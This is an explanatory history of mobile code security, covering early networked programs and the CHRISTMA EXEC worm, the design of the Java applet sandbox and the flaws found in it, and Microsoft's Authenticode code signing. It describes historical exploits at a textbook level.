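# Mobile code security: a history of running strangers' programs, from Java applets to AI agents

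## What is mobile code, and which security assumptions did it overturn?

Mobile code is program code that crosses a network and executes on the machine where it arrives. This definition comes from *Mobile Code and Security* (McGraw and Felten, 1998), which lists Java, JavaScript, ActiveX, PostScript and Word macros among its examples. It describes the most powerful form as code that runs unchanged on different kinds of machines, such as Unix workstations and Windows PCs, so a programmer can write it once without knowing where it will run. Scripts in web pages are the most familiar kind today. A newer, related case is an AI agent that loads a stranger's instructions and follows them with its user's authority.

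Computer security developed on shared machines, where known people logged in and ran software that an administrator had installed. Most of its mechanisms exist to decide what a given person may do. Running somebody else's program was already a risk, but mobile code brought in programs that nobody on the receiving end had chosen with any care. From the 1990s on, engineers had to rework security mechanisms to handle these programs.

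### How code travels

Most mobile code moves because someone asks for it. A browser requests a page, the server sends a program with it, and the browser runs the program. Felmetsger and Vigna call this "code on demand" in *Exploiting OS-level Mechanisms to Implement Mobile Code Security*, and their standard example is Java applets (small programs embedded in web pages).

Code can also go the other way, as in remote evaluation, where a client uploads a program and the server runs it. For example, a document sent to a PostScript printer is a program that the printer runs to draw the page. A database query in SQL is also sent to a server to run, and running it next to the data saves a good deal of network traffic.

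A mobile agent is a program that moves between machines partway through its run. It stops on one machine and resumes on the next with some or all of its working state, and may do this many times. *Security for Mobile Agents* gives the example of a specialised search of a huge text database, where moving the program to the data may be more efficient than moving the data to the program. The paper distinguishes mobile agents from Java, where the code travels without any state.

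### Before the Web

The idea is as old as the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the Internet. *Decode Encode Language (DEL)* (Rulifson, 1969), the fifth of the memos in which the network's designers worked out their plans, describes a user in Utah who wants to work with NLS, an interactive display system on a distant machine. Sending every button press across the network would load two time-shared computers at once. So the Utah machine would first request a program from NLS, compile it into its own machine code and run it locally. That program would handle the immediate feedback on the screen and send messages to the distant machine only when it had to. Rulifson also liked that remote users would get each new feature the next time they connected, because the NLS programmers would update the program they sent out.

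He lists speed, economy and convenience as the advantages. Six people had attended the working group's first meeting, in October 1968, and in a community that small it was easy to know who had written a program.

In December 1987 a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on an IBM terminal and sent it to some friends, according to Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999). The program, CHRISTMA EXEC, was a script in REXX, a command language of IBM's mainframe system VM/CMS. *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* (Ducklin, 2022) describes how it worked. The file opened with a comment that "browsing this file is no fun at all" and an instruction to type CHRISTMAS instead. Anyone who did so saw the tree, while the script read two of the user's files, NAMES (an address book) and NETLOG (a record of regular contacts), and sent a copy of itself to everyone it found there.

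It deleted nothing, but its copies alone clogged the academic networks BITNET and EARN and IBM's internal network, VNET. *Worms*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, calls this an unintended denial of service. The researcher Steve White told Time that IBM's mail system finally crashed.

The slides also explain that people ran it because it came from a regular correspondent. That correspondent was real, but had neither written the program nor meant to send it. The standard advice did not help much. CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, told users in a bulletin about a BITNET worm not to run any program without first browsing it or discussing it with the sender. But the opening lines of CHRISTMA EXEC discouraged people from browsing it, and a sender who had enjoyed the tree might well have recommended it.

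In a message of 21 December 1987, Ross Patterson wrote that such a program needs a large number of machines able to run it, a way for users to receive unsolicited files in runnable form, and a good source of addresses. He thought the Internet was safe from this worm because its file transfer program did not send people files they had not asked for. Frantz (1999) returned to the message in *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party*, while the Melissa e-mail virus was spreading, and remarked on the irony.

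People more commonly got strangers' programs as shareware or freeware. McGraw and Felten describe users searching an index of public file servers, then downloading, installing and running a program they had picked. Most people did this even though everyone agreed it was a bad idea. By the late 1980s, some authors published a checksum, a short value computed from the program, which users could recompute to detect whether the file had changed in transit. But an attacker who could replace the program could often replace the checksum too, and a match didn't show that the author was honest.

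Nathaniel Borenstein's 1994 paper *EMail With A Mind of Its Own* describes "active mail", messages containing a program that runs when the recipient opens them. Borenstein wanted people to be able to read such a message without harm even if it came from their "mortal enemy". His language, Safe-Tcl, was the existing scripting language Tcl with every command that accessed files or ran system programs removed. What remained could not interact with anything, so he added limited replacements. A Safe-Tcl message could store data only in a designated place, and it could send mail or print only after showing the user the data and getting consent.

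He acknowledged that the most dangerous commands tend to be the most general ones, so removing each one rules out applications, particularly those the designers never thought of. Any Safe-Tcl program could also read what any other had stored, because the system could not tell which messages belonged to the same application. General Magic's Telescript, from the same period, was a language for programs that travel from machine to machine.

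Sibert, writing around 1996 about documents that carry hidden instructions, argued that a system that always asks for confirmation is little better than one that never does, because hardly anyone thinks before answering "OK". His evidence is informal, but CHRISTMA EXEC supports his argument. Its recipients had to save the file and run it by hand, and by his account they almost always did.

The first Web pages were static. Java and JavaScript then let a server supply programs as content, so users no longer had to install them. McGraw and Felten point out that a user might not even notice requesting and running one. Shareware users at least knew that they were installing a program.

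### The older model of protection

It helps to have the vocabulary of the model that these programs ran into.

The *host* is the computer, or the runtime system on it, that runs a visiting program. For example, a browser is the host of the scripts in a page. The *principal* is the person or organisation to whom the system attributes an action when deciding whether to allow it. If Alice's word processor saves a letter, the principal is Alice.

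A *reference monitor* is a tamper-proof component that checks every access a program attempts, such as the part of an operating system that compares each request to open a file with the list of users allowed to open it. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For Alice's letter, it includes the operating system's core, the login program and the hardware, because a fault in any of them could let a stranger read the letter.

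*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. A spelling checker needs only a dictionary and the letter it is checking, so it should not be able to open a network connection.

On a traditional shared machine, the first four work well together. After Alice logs in, the system marks every program she starts with her identity, and the reference monitor checks her rights. The system does not follow least privilege well, because every program she starts, even the spelling checker, gets all her rights. This rarely mattered while programs came from the machine's administrator or from a manufacturer with a reputation to lose.

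### Chess's list

David Chess of IBM, who later helped write a history of the Christmas worm (Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), in *Merry christma*, tell it from inside the company), went through the older model looking for what it took for granted. Chess, in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems*, a 1998 survey, pairs each assumption with its negation for mobile code:

| Theme | Older assumption | With mobile code |
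|---|---|---|
| Programs and persons | Each action traces to an identifiable person, who intends it | Perhaps no identifiable person stands behind the action, and no particular person need intend it |
| | The action and the user's rights settle whether to permit it | They do not, because the program may not reflect the user's intent |
| | Only people known to the system run programs on it | Someone unknown to the system may be the best judge of whether a program should run |
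| | Each user has one security domain | One user may need many, with different treatment for different actions |
| | Single-user machines need no security | They do |
| Trojan horses | Nearly all programs come from identifiable, generally trusted sources | Many come from unknown or untrusted ones |
| | Law and custom restrain a program's users from acting against its maker | The users may be strangers whom neither restrains |
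| Origin of attacks | Serious threats come from attackers running programs to get unauthorised results | Serious threats come from authorised users running programs that exploit those users' rights |
| Programs stay put | Programs rarely cross administrative boundaries, and only when people send them | Programs cross often, and can arrange their own transmission and copying |
| | A running program stays on one machine | It can move between machines |
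| | A program runs on one operating system | It may run on many |
| | The operating system provides the security | Interpreters, runtime libraries and receiving programs must share the work |

In the row on the origin of attacks, Chess's distinction is about who runs the program, not whether the attacker is an outsider. In the older picture, an attacker sits at a keyboard, or breaks in to reach one, and tries to do something the rules forbid. In the newer picture, the person running the program is a legitimate user who breaks no rule. CHRISTMA EXEC already fit the newer picture, because its users had every right to read their own address books and send files to their friends.

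The same worm shows that knowing the source of a program gives less protection than it seems to. Recipients could identify the sender, but someone else had written the worm, and a message from a friend seems trustworthy whether or not the friend has looked inside it.

Experts had long dealt with these risks by advising against letting programs execute on arrival or making it too easy for users to run what they received. Chess argues that the popularity of active web pages had made this advice useless, because a security community that could only say "do not allow" had nothing to offer people who wanted them.

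Later researchers challenged the last row. Safe-Tcl clearly illustrates Chess's point, since its language interpreter provides protection independently of the operating system. But an interpreter that enforces security becomes part of the trusted computing base, along with all its bugs. McGraw and Felten concede that Java's approach fails unless the Java virtual machine, which runs applets, works perfectly. Felmetsger and Vigna thought that designers of mobile agent systems kept reinventing, sometimes insecurely, protections that operating systems already had.

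The DAGO system gives each arriving agent a temporary Unix account with limited rights, confines it to a small part of the file system and deletes the account when the agent finishes. It applies the principle of least privilege using ordinary operating-system features. DAGO treats the program itself as a user, which suggests that the fault in the older model lay less in the operating system's checks than in applying them to the person running the program.

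### A viewer that deletes files

The user's name is the wrong thing to check. Suppose Alice clicks on a document in an unfamiliar format, and her browser fetches and installs a viewer for it. Chiueh's *Secure mobile code execution service* lists such viewers as a kind of mobile code, and notes that these programs run in the context of the user who downloads them and can delete files.

When the viewer starts, the operating system marks it with Alice's identity. The viewer displays the document, then requests the deletion of Alice's thesis. The reference monitor finds that the principal is Alice and that she owns the thesis. Owners may delete their files, so the monitor grants the request and the thesis is deleted. The viewer did not need to exploit a bug, because no component malfunctioned.

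The older check is a function of three things, which one can write as

allow(user, operation, object).

Suppose that on another day Alice types the command to delete the thesis herself. The monitor receives (Alice, delete, thesis), exactly what it received from the viewer. Because it decides from this input alone, it must give the same answer in both cases, even though only Alice's request should succeed. Allowing the request lets the viewer destroy her work, while refusing it stops Alice from managing her own files. Keeping more careful records of Alice's rights won't help, because the input doesn't show whether the request came from Alice or the viewer.

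Chess's IBM Research web page, *Things that Go Bump in the Net*, traces the problem to systems that base privileges on who is running a program and hardly at all on which program it is. A game downloaded from a newsgroup can therefore read any file its player can read and mail it anywhere in the world. It can also rearrange a few bytes in a file, which might go unnoticed for much longer than a deletion.

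The obvious repair is to add the program to the input:

allow(user, program, operation, object).

Now the viewer can have the right to read one document and nothing else, while Alice's own delete command keeps its full powers. In Chess's terms, Alice now has several security domains. But somebody still has to decide what each program may do, and nobody has done that for a program that arrived two seconds ago. Some programs also need dangerous rights to be useful. Sibert gives the example of electronic commerce software, which a malicious program could use to make a purchase that no automated check can distinguish from one the owner wanted. To prevent that, the system would have to work out what the owner intended, which he thought would probably never be possible. Naming the program in the check limits the damage a malicious program can do, but it does not identify which programs are malicious.

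One way around the missing decision is to make it once for all unknown programs and permit them very little. This is usually called a sandbox, but *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* (Maass, Sales and colleagues, 2016) reviewed a decade of research papers from five leading conferences and found no widely accepted definition of the term. For mobile code, the useful definition is an environment that limits what a program can reach, whoever wrote it. Safe-Tcl's treatment of incoming mail and DAGO's walled-off file system both fit this definition. A virus scanner does not, because it tries to recognise bad programs and leaves the others with all their user's rights.

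### Malicious code and malicious hosts

The dangers described so far are those a program poses to the machine that runs it. The machine can also harm a mobile agent. Suppose Alice sends an agent to buy an airline ticket for no more than $400. The seller's computer executes the agent, so it can read the $400 limit from the agent's memory and quote $399. It can also alter the list of cheaper fares that the agent collected elsewhere, or not run the agent at all. This is called the malicious-host problem. Chess hints at it in the row about law and custom, because the people running a program may be strangers to its owner, with nothing to restrain them.

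NIST, the US standards institute, separates the two problems in its guidance on mobile agents, listing six techniques for protecting the machine that receives agents (the host) and seven for protecting the agents themselves. The host has far more control than the agent because it executes every one of the agent's instructions and can in principle check or refuse each one. It also supplies the agent's memory and everything the agent learns about the outside world. Felmetsger and Vigna state that DAGO, their system for confining agents, does nothing to protect an agent from a malicious host.

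The problems combine when an agent visits more than one host. A malicious host can rewrite a benign agent and send it on, so the next host receives a malicious program that appears to come from a reputable source. Felmetsger and Vigna call such an agent "brainwashed", and point out that the principal of even an unaltered agent could be its developer, the person who signed the code, the person who dispatched it, or the last machine it came from. Under the rule on the IBM page, a host should trust an agent only as much as it trusts the least trusted party that could have altered the agent's code or state.

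## How did the Java applet sandbox work, and how was it broken?

Java 1.0 had the first sandbox that large numbers of ordinary Web users encountered. Sun Microsystems released the language in mid-1995 with HotJava, its own browser, written in Java. Netscape soon built Java into version 2.0 of Navigator, then the leading browser. Both browsers ran every applet under a single strict policy.

*Securing Java*, a 1999 book by McGraw and Felten, lists the default rules under the heading "What Untrusted Java Code Can't Do." An applet may not read, write, delete or rename a file on the user's machine, or check whether a file exists. It may not start another program or find out the user's name. Any separate window it opens must carry a banner marking it as untrusted. It may open a network connection only to the server it came from.

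### From the server to the screen

Suppose Alice opens a page that contains a calendar applet. The applet's programmer has already compiled its Java source into bytecode. Bytecode is instructions for an imaginary computer, the Java virtual machine, which software can imitate on any real one. The compiler stores the bytecode in class files. A class defines one kind of object, with its data fields and the operations (methods) that work on them, so the calendar might have one class for dates and another for alarms.

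Alice's browser fetches these files through a component called the class loader. It gives the applets from each source a separate name space, which is a directory of class names and the classes they refer to. As Securing Java's *The Class Loader Architecture* explains, two sites can then each supply a class named "laptop" without confusion, and neither site's applet can access the other's classes. The class loader also searches Java's built-in classes before any downloaded ones. Otherwise an applet could replace a security component with its own version.

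The verifier then examines the bytecode. It cannot rely on the compiler having enforced Java's rules, because an attacker can write bytecode by hand. Securing Java's *The Verifier* describes four passes:

1. Check the format of the file, which must begin with the hexadecimal number CAFEBABE.
2. Check whatever does not require reading the instructions, such as whether references to other classes have a legal form.
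3. Trace the flow of data through the instructions.
4. While the program runs, make the checks that had to wait, such as whether a method that the applet calls in another class exists.

The third pass is the most difficult. Instructions leave intermediate values on a working stack, and at each point in the program the stack must have the same size and hold the same types of value, whichever path led there. If one branch leaves a number on the stack, another leaves a reference to an object, and the branches then meet, the verifier rejects the program because the next instruction might treat the number as a reference and access an arbitrary place in memory.

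Once the applet is running, it can reach the operating system only through Java's library, which runs a check before each dangerous operation. If the applet tries to write a file, the library first calls a method named checkWrite on the security manager, a single Java object that the browser installs when it starts and keeps until it closes. The security manager takes into account where the requesting code came from, typically by looking for downloaded classes in the chain of calls behind the request. To refuse, it throws an exception, an error signal that cancels the operation. Securing Java's *The Security Manager* points out that a hostile applet can catch the exception and go on to try one forbidden operation after another without Alice noticing.

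### Why everything depended on type safety

An operating system usually relies on hardware to keep each program in its own region of memory. Inside the browser, however, Java applets shared memory with the library and the security manager, and only type safety separated them. Type safety is the rule that a program can perform an operation on an object only if the operation is valid for the object's class. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) list two advantages of this design: it fits inside other software, such as a browser, and calls between applet and library run faster because the processor does not have to switch between memory regions.

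With this design, one type error can defeat the whole sandbox. Securing Java's *Type Safety* gives a slightly contrived example. An applet defines a class Alarm with a method turnOn, which sets the first field of an Alarm object to "true". In the example, the first field of Java's own class Applet is fileAccessAllowed. If the applet could run turnOn on an Applet object, the method would set fileAccessAllowed to "true" and give the applet access to the disk. The security manager would not have stopped this change, because the applet would have made it without calling the library.

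The security manager is just as exposed. Java keeps the reference to it in a private field of a class named System, and if that field is empty, Java allows every operation. *Security and the Virtual Machine*, a textbook chapter, shows an applet that empties the field. The Java compiler refuses to compile this applet because the field is private, but an attacker can write the same two instructions directly in bytecode. The security manager is an ordinary object, so only the runtime's enforcement of types and access rules protects it from such bytecode.

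*The Three Parts of the Default Sandbox*, in *Securing Java*, argues that a failure in the verifier, class loader or security manager breaks the whole sandbox, although people in 1996 often described them as three layers of defence. The security manager relies on class loaders to label code correctly as trusted or untrusted. Class loaders rely on the security manager to stop applets from creating their own class loaders. Bytecode that gets past the verifier can subvert both.

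Even a perfect verifier could not have caught every type error, because Java lets a program use an array of a narrower type where it expects a wider one. For example, a method that expects an array of fruit will accept an array of apples, and may then try to store a pear in it. Only a check when the pear is stored can catch this, so the code for that check had to be right as well. That code was part of a trusted computing base that was large and had no clear boundary. Securing Java's *Is There Really a Java Security Policy?* puts the runtime system at more than 28,000 lines, not counting the virtual machine.

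### What the Princeton researchers found

Two of the Princeton researchers, Wallach and Dean, had already demonstrated several attacks on HotJava in *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser* (November 1995). With Felten, they then examined both HotJava, still an alpha release, and Navigator 2.0, a finished product. They sorted the flaws into classes to understand how they had arisen.

Some flaws were simple programming mistakes. HotJava stored the addresses of its proxy servers, the machines through which a browser can fetch pages, in variables that any applet could change. An applet needed only six Java statements to send all the user's web traffic through the attacker's machine, where the attacker could read and edit anything unencrypted.

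Dean and colleagues also distinguish attacks by who has to take part. In a two-party attack, the web server that supplies the applet cooperates. In a three-party attack, Charlie writes a useful applet with a hidden purpose, Bob innocently puts it on his web page, and Alice visits the page. Dean and colleagues consider three-party attacks more dangerous because Bob doesn't have to collude and a popular applet may spread to many sites. The rule on network connections ought to protect Alice, since it lets the applet connect only to Bob's server and Charlie must find another way to get her data out.

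Butler Lampson had described this difficulty 23 years earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The confinement problem is how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking messages and shared files does not solve it, because the program can still encode data in the bill for its services. It can also open and close a file in a pattern that a second program detects by trying to open the same file. Or it can vary how much it computes and uses the disk, and the second program can read the pattern from the machine's performance.

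Lampson uses the term covert channel for a route, like this last one, that nobody intended to carry information at all. He proposes controlling the program's effect on the machine, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Where that takes too many resources, he suggests limiting how much data can leak.

Charlie had an easier route, through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the names of machines into numeric addresses. His applet could look up an invented name such as alice-runs-payroll.charlie.org. The query went to the name server for charlie.org, which Charlie ran, so he received whatever message the applet had put in the name. His server could send instructions back as a list of addresses, which didn't have to belong to real machines. Each address was 32 bits long, enough for four characters.

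These lookups passed through some firewalls, and in HotJava they worked even when the user had selected "no network access". Sun said it would close the channel, but it was still open in the Java Development Kit and in Netscape's browser. Netscape later issued a patch. The Princeton paper calls this a covert channel, though by Lampson's definition it is closer to a legitimate channel, such as a bill sent to a customer, because DNS is meant to carry information. The Princeton researchers knew of no analysis of subtler covert channels in Java, such as signalling through timing.

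An applet can also do damage without sending anything out. It can loop forever, use up the machine's memory, or seize a lock, the mechanism that stops two parts of a program from using something at the same time. A short piece of code locked HotJava's status line and stopped the browser from loading any more pages. A similar attack on Netscape blocked all lookups of machine names, which prevented any new connections. If the applet waits a few minutes before attacking, the user will probably blame whichever page is open by then.

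Sun told the researchers that it considered denial of service a low priority. *Plugs for Java's Security Holes* (McGraw and Felten, 1997) likewise separates applets that are merely annoying from those that breach security. The locks would have been fairly easy to protect by hiding them from applets. Processor time and memory are harder to protect, because many legitimate programs need a lot of both and a strict limit would stop them too.

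### The DNS attack, with numbers

DNS also defeated the rule on network connections itself. That rule matters most on company networks. A firewall blocks connections from outside, but an applet runs on a machine inside, and many companies had little protection against attacks from there. To enforce the rule, Java had to decide whether the machine an applet wanted to reach was the one it came from. It did so in three steps:

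1. Look up all the addresses of the server that supplied the applet.
2. Look up all the addresses of the machine the applet wants to reach.
3. If any address appears in both lists, allow the connection.

Comparing lists allows for names that have several addresses, but an attacker can exploit it. Securing Java's *Jumping the Firewall* gives an example. The attacker runs a web server, www.attacker.org, at 172.16.16.16 and wants to reach target.victim.org, an internal machine at 10.10.10.2. Someone at 10.10.10.1, on the same internal network, visits the attacker's page, and the browser runs its applet. The applet then requests a connection to bogus.attacker.org.

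Step 1 produces the list {172.16.16.16}. In step 2, the query goes to the attacker's name server, because the owner of a domain answers for every name in it. That server returns {10.10.10.2, 172.16.16.16}. Because 172.16.16.16 is in both lists, step 3 allows the connection. Java then connects to the first address on the second list, 10.10.10.2.

The attacker now has a connection to the internal machine from behind the firewall. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the risk with an applet that exploited an old security hole in the mail program sendmail to run Unix commands of their choosing.

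The attacker supplied the data for one of the program's three steps, although the policy was sound and the program carried out the steps correctly. The fix stored the numeric address of the server that had supplied the applet and allowed connections only to that address, so the attacker's name server no longer affected the decision. Steve Gibbons had found the same flaw about four weeks before the Princeton team announced it. He reported it to Sun, which did not fix it. After USA Today ran the story, Sun and Netscape promised a repair within days, and it came quickly.

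### Breaking the type system

In March 1996 the Princeton team broke Java's type safety. The attack first targeted the rule that an applet may not create a class loader. Creating an object runs a special method called a constructor, which the Java language requires to begin by calling another constructor of its own class or its parent class. The constructor of the built-in ClassLoader class calls the security manager, which throws an exception if the call originated from an applet. An applet's attempt to create a class loader should therefore fail immediately.

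The Java language also forbids a constructor from catching that exception and continuing, but the verifier accepted bytecode that did so. The applet caught the exception and kept the partly constructed class loader, which still worked because ClassLoader had no data fields left to initialize.

An applet with its own class loader could make one name refer to two different classes. Securing Java's *Applets Running Wild* describes two classes, A and B, that both refer to a class named C. The hostile class loader links that name to class C1 for A and to class C2 for B. A creates an object of class C1 and passes it to B. The verifier accepts the exchange because both classes use the name C. B can then read and change a field that is private in C1 if the matching field in C2 is public. This working version of the Alarm example gave the applet access to the security manager's private variables.

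Sun and Netscape left the gap in the verifier open. Instead, they added a marker that only ClassLoader's own constructor could set, and made class loaders without it useless. Later attacks got around this protection.

David Hopwood, at Oxford, found another way to break the sandbox the same month. Java trusted classes from the local disk and distrusted those from the network. To find a class on disk, it turned the dots in a package name such as java.io into slashes. The language forbade package names that began with a slash, but the runtime accepted them, so such a name could point to any file on the disk. An attacker could get a file onto the disk because Netscape's browser saved copies of what it downloaded. If the applet could determine the name of a saved copy, the code in that copy ran as trusted and could load ordinary machine code with all the user's rights.

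Dean and colleagues found that the security manager met none of the standard requirements for a reference monitor, which must always be invoked, be tamperproof and be verifiable. If a library programmer forgot to call the security manager, the operation was open to everyone. The class-loader attack could alter it. It was also not verifiable, because Java's type system had no formal description and nobody could prove that the verifier was correct.

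They also cite a precedent from the Anderson report, a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which describes an attempt to build a secure subset of the language Fortran. The operators of a shared Honeywell computer had removed file access and subroutines from its Fortran but overlooked the "assigned GOTO", which jumps to a location held in a variable. Here too the flaw was type confusion. The compiler did not distinguish such variables from ordinary integers, so an attacker could break the system by filling an array with numbers that were really machine instructions and then jumping to them.

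The Princeton team concluded that Java could not easily be made secure in its existing form. They thought the language, the bytecode and the runtime system all needed significant redesign.

### Three years of flaws

"A Chronology of Problems" in *Securing Java* lists 16 serious flaws from 1996 to 1998. They appear below, after the 1995 HotJava report. "Full control" means an applet could do anything on the user's machine.

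| Date | Found by | Flaw or result |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1995 | Wallach, Dean | Several attacks on HotJava |
| Feb 1996 | Dean, Felten, Wallach; Gibbons independently | DNS check opens internal networks to applets |
| Mar 1996 | Hopwood | Attacker's code passes as local code; full control |
| Mar 1996 | Dean, Felten, Wallach | Verifier and class-loader flaws; full control |
| May 1996 | Cargill and the Princeton team | Interpreter flaw; full control |
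| Jun 1996 | Hopwood | Two cooperating applets confuse types; full control |
| Jun 1996 | Balfanz, Dean, Felten | Flaw in array types; full control |
| Jul 1996 | Cargill, Balfanz, Dean, Felten | Interpreter flaw; attacks on internal network services |
| Aug 1996 | Balfanz, Felten | Applet joins a protected package in Internet Explorer; access to files and network |
| Feb 1997 | Laurie and "Major Malfunction" | Two flaws, one in Netscape's browser and a worse one in Microsoft's |
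| Mar 1997 | JavaSoft, Sun's Java division | Error deep in the virtual machine, affecting all browsers |
| Apr 1997 | Princeton team | Flaw in the new code-signing system; applet gains maximum privilege |
| May 1997 | Kimera group, University of Washington | 27 errors in commercial verifiers |
| Jul 1997 | Kimera group | Applet reads private keys from the browser's memory |
| Aug 1997 | Mesander | Mishandled web redirects |
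| Jul 1998 | Balfanz, Dean, Felten, Wallach | Class loader can redefine built-in classes; exploitable in Netscape 4.0 |

Researchers found no major holes for six months after August 1996, and some enthusiasts began to claim that none were left. Then Sun released version 1.1 of the Java Development Kit, and new holes turned up. McGraw and Felten conclude that each major release brings new features, and new mistakes with them.

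The Kimera group's work is the best evidence of how much the sandbox depended on type safety. The group wrote its own verifier, generated millions of test programs by mutation, and used them to compare its verifier with the commercial ones. Sun played down the errors this exposed. The group then wrote an applet that used a type-safety error to read the user's private keys, browsing history and e-mail address from memory. According to Securing Java, the applet's main purpose was to show how easily the problems Sun had called "less serious" could become full attacks.

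### The defenders' case, and the attacks of 2012 and 2013

Java's defenders could argue that the process of finding and fixing flaws was working. Outsiders had found every flaw in the table except JavaSoft's own, and the vendors had usually fixed them in the next browser release. Few products of the time had received such close scrutiny, and the Princeton team itself suspected that competing systems would have done no better under it.

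A sandbox also limits the damage from bugs. If a bug in Alice's calendar applet makes it try to overwrite one of her files, the security manager blocks the write. A trusted Java program outside the sandbox has no such restriction, and McGraw and Felten note that it can cause serious trouble if it is malicious or merely buggy.

This second argument holds up well. The argument from patching works only if friendly researchers find each flaw before criminals do and the vendor fixes it in time. Attackers were already using a hostile applet against Java 7 when the fix arrived in August 2012. According to GCVE's *CVE-2012-4681* (2012), the applet first obtained classes that Java reserves for the system. It then used reflection, a feature for finding and using parts of a program by name, to make a trusted class appear to be the caller. That let it change private fields, as the class-loader attack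 had done in 1996.

Oracle, which had bought Sun, released an emergency patch on 30 August. The security researcher Nico Waisman, quoted in Dark Reading, noted that some researchers claimed to have reported the flaws months before. The patch also stopped all the complete sandbox escapes that the Polish company Security Explorations had built. But a day later, the company's *New security issue affecting Java SE 7 Update 7* (2012) announced another flaw. Combined with older bugs that Oracle had not yet fixed, it defeated the whole sandbox again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Oracle's Java exploit patch still leaves vulnerabilities*, the company's founder, Adam Gowdiak, said that 25 issues were still waiting for later updates.

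In January 2013 attackers were exploiting another flaw, which let an applet grant itself permission to run any code. The US government's alert, CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, warned that visiting a compromised website could be enough for an attack to succeed and that more such flaws were likely. It advised users to consider disabling Java in their browsers even after installing Oracle's fix, which also made browsers prompt the user before running unsigned applets. In early February, ahead of schedule, Oracle released an update that closed at least 50 more holes, one of them already under attack, according to Krebs on Security (2013). The antivirus company Kaspersky claimed that the Java plug-in was responsible for half of all cyber attacks in 2012, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is finally killing off the Java browser plugin* (2016), which doesn't explain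 how Kaspersky counted them.

Browser makers responded by removing support for the Java plug-in. Apple had stopped including Java by default in OS X several years before 2016, and by late 2015 Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge no longer supported applets. Taft (2016), in *Oracle Dropping Java Browser Plug-In in JDK 9*, gives security as the main reason browsers were phasing out NPAPI, the interface the plug-in used. AppleInsider's *Oracle to phase out much maligned Java browser plugin* points out another reason, which is that newer web standards such as HTML5 had made plug-ins redundant. Adobe's Flash was losing its place in the browser too.

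In January 2016 Oracle announced that it would deprecate the plug-in in version 9 of the Java Development Kit and remove it in a later release. It suggested moving applets to Java Web Start, which launches Java programs without a plug-in. The government alert of January 2013 had listed Web Start as another route for the same attack.

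## What does a signature on a program prove?

Microsoft relied on signatures rather than a sandbox like Sun's. Its ActiveX technology, included in Internet Explorer 3.0 in August 1996, let a web page make the browser download and run a component called a control. Controls could contain Java bytecode but were usually ordinary Windows machine code. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, such a control could scan the user's hard drive or turn off the computer.

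Nothing limited an ActiveX control once it was running, so any protection had to come before it ran. Microsoft provided that protection through Authenticode, a code-signing system that let users see who had signed a control and whether anyone had changed it since. The user, or the user's employer, then decided whether to run it.

### From the publisher's key to Alice's browser

Suppose a small company, Birch Software, publishes a calendar control, and Alice visits a page that uses it. Signing and checking take six steps:

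1. Birch generates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it.
2. Birch sends its name, address and public key to a certificate authority, a company that checks identities. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate, which is a file that ties Birch's name to its public key. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key.
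3. Birch computes a hash of the finished control. This is a short number like the checksums that some shareware authors published, but the method makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.
4. Birch uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. It attaches the signature and the certificate to the control.
5. Alice's browser checks the authority's signature on the certificate. It then uses Birch's public key to recover the hash from the signature, computes the hash of the file that arrived, and compares the two.
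6. The browser checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it before its expiry date. Authorities publish lists of revoked certificates for this purpose.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Let Birch's public key be the pair (33, 3), its private key 7, and the hash of its control 4. Birch computes the signature as the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. Alice's browser takes the remainder when 16³ is divided by 33 and gets 4 back. If someone has altered the control so that its hash is 5, the hash doesn't match the 4 and the browser rejects the signature. To sign the altered version, an attacker would need the private key. That key is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that are chosen to be impractical to factor.

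Without a time stamp, a browser cannot tell whether Birch signed the control before or after the certificate expired. Version 2.0 of Authenticode therefore added a verifiable time stamp, as Microsoft's *Important Release Information* explains. A signature time-stamped while the certificate was valid still counts after the certificate expires.

If every check succeeds, Alice knows that the control has not changed since someone signed it with a private key that a certificate authority had accepted as Birch's. She can conclude that Birch signed it only if Birch kept the key secret and the authority did its job.

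Birch's signature doesn't prove that Birch wrote the control. In RISKS Digest (1997), a moderated forum on the dangers of computers, Edward Felten of the Princeton team pointed out that anybody can remove an author's signature or add their own. He wrote that a signature shows, at best, that the signer recently endorsed the program. He thought this was more useful than proof of authorship, since most people care more about whether their company's computer department has approved a program than about who wrote it.

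The signature also doesn't prove that the control is safe. Birch may be malicious, may have unknowingly signed a file that already contained a virus, or may be bad at writing secure code. Securing Java's *Challenges for Secure Mobile Code* adds that a well-meaning signer's opinion of a program may not be worth much if the signer lacks technical expertise.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft argued for signatures by comparing downloaded programs with boxed ones sold in shops. A shop customer could see who had published a program and whether its packaging was intact, but programs on the Internet came with no such assurance. In its *Proposal for Authenticating Code Via the Internet*, Microsoft looked for criteria that would make people regard downloaded software as being as safe as shrink-wrapped software. In a list of answers about Authenticode, the company even argued that signatures were more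 secure than holograms and shrink-wrap, which a criminal can counterfeit.

Microsoft acknowledged in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) that Authenticode doesn't check programs for bugs or malicious intent. It expected accountability to protect users instead. Publishers who had to put their names to their code would increasingly offer the quality that customers found in shops, and a victim would know whom to contact or, in extreme cases, take action against. Publishers also had to make a binding pledge not to sign programs that contained viruses or would otherwise damage a person's computer, according to O'Reilly's *Microsoft's Authenticode Technology*.

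Microsoft ran Java applets in a sandbox and presented signing as a complement, for programs that needed more access than a sandbox allowed. This was a reasonable point, and Sun and Netscape had already announced plans to let signed applets out of the sandbox.

By default, Internet Explorer 3.0 was set to "High" and refused unsigned controls. At "Medium" it asked the user whether to run them, and at "Low" it ran everything. Microsoft advised against using "Low" under any circumstances. An administrator could lock all of a company's browsers at "High".

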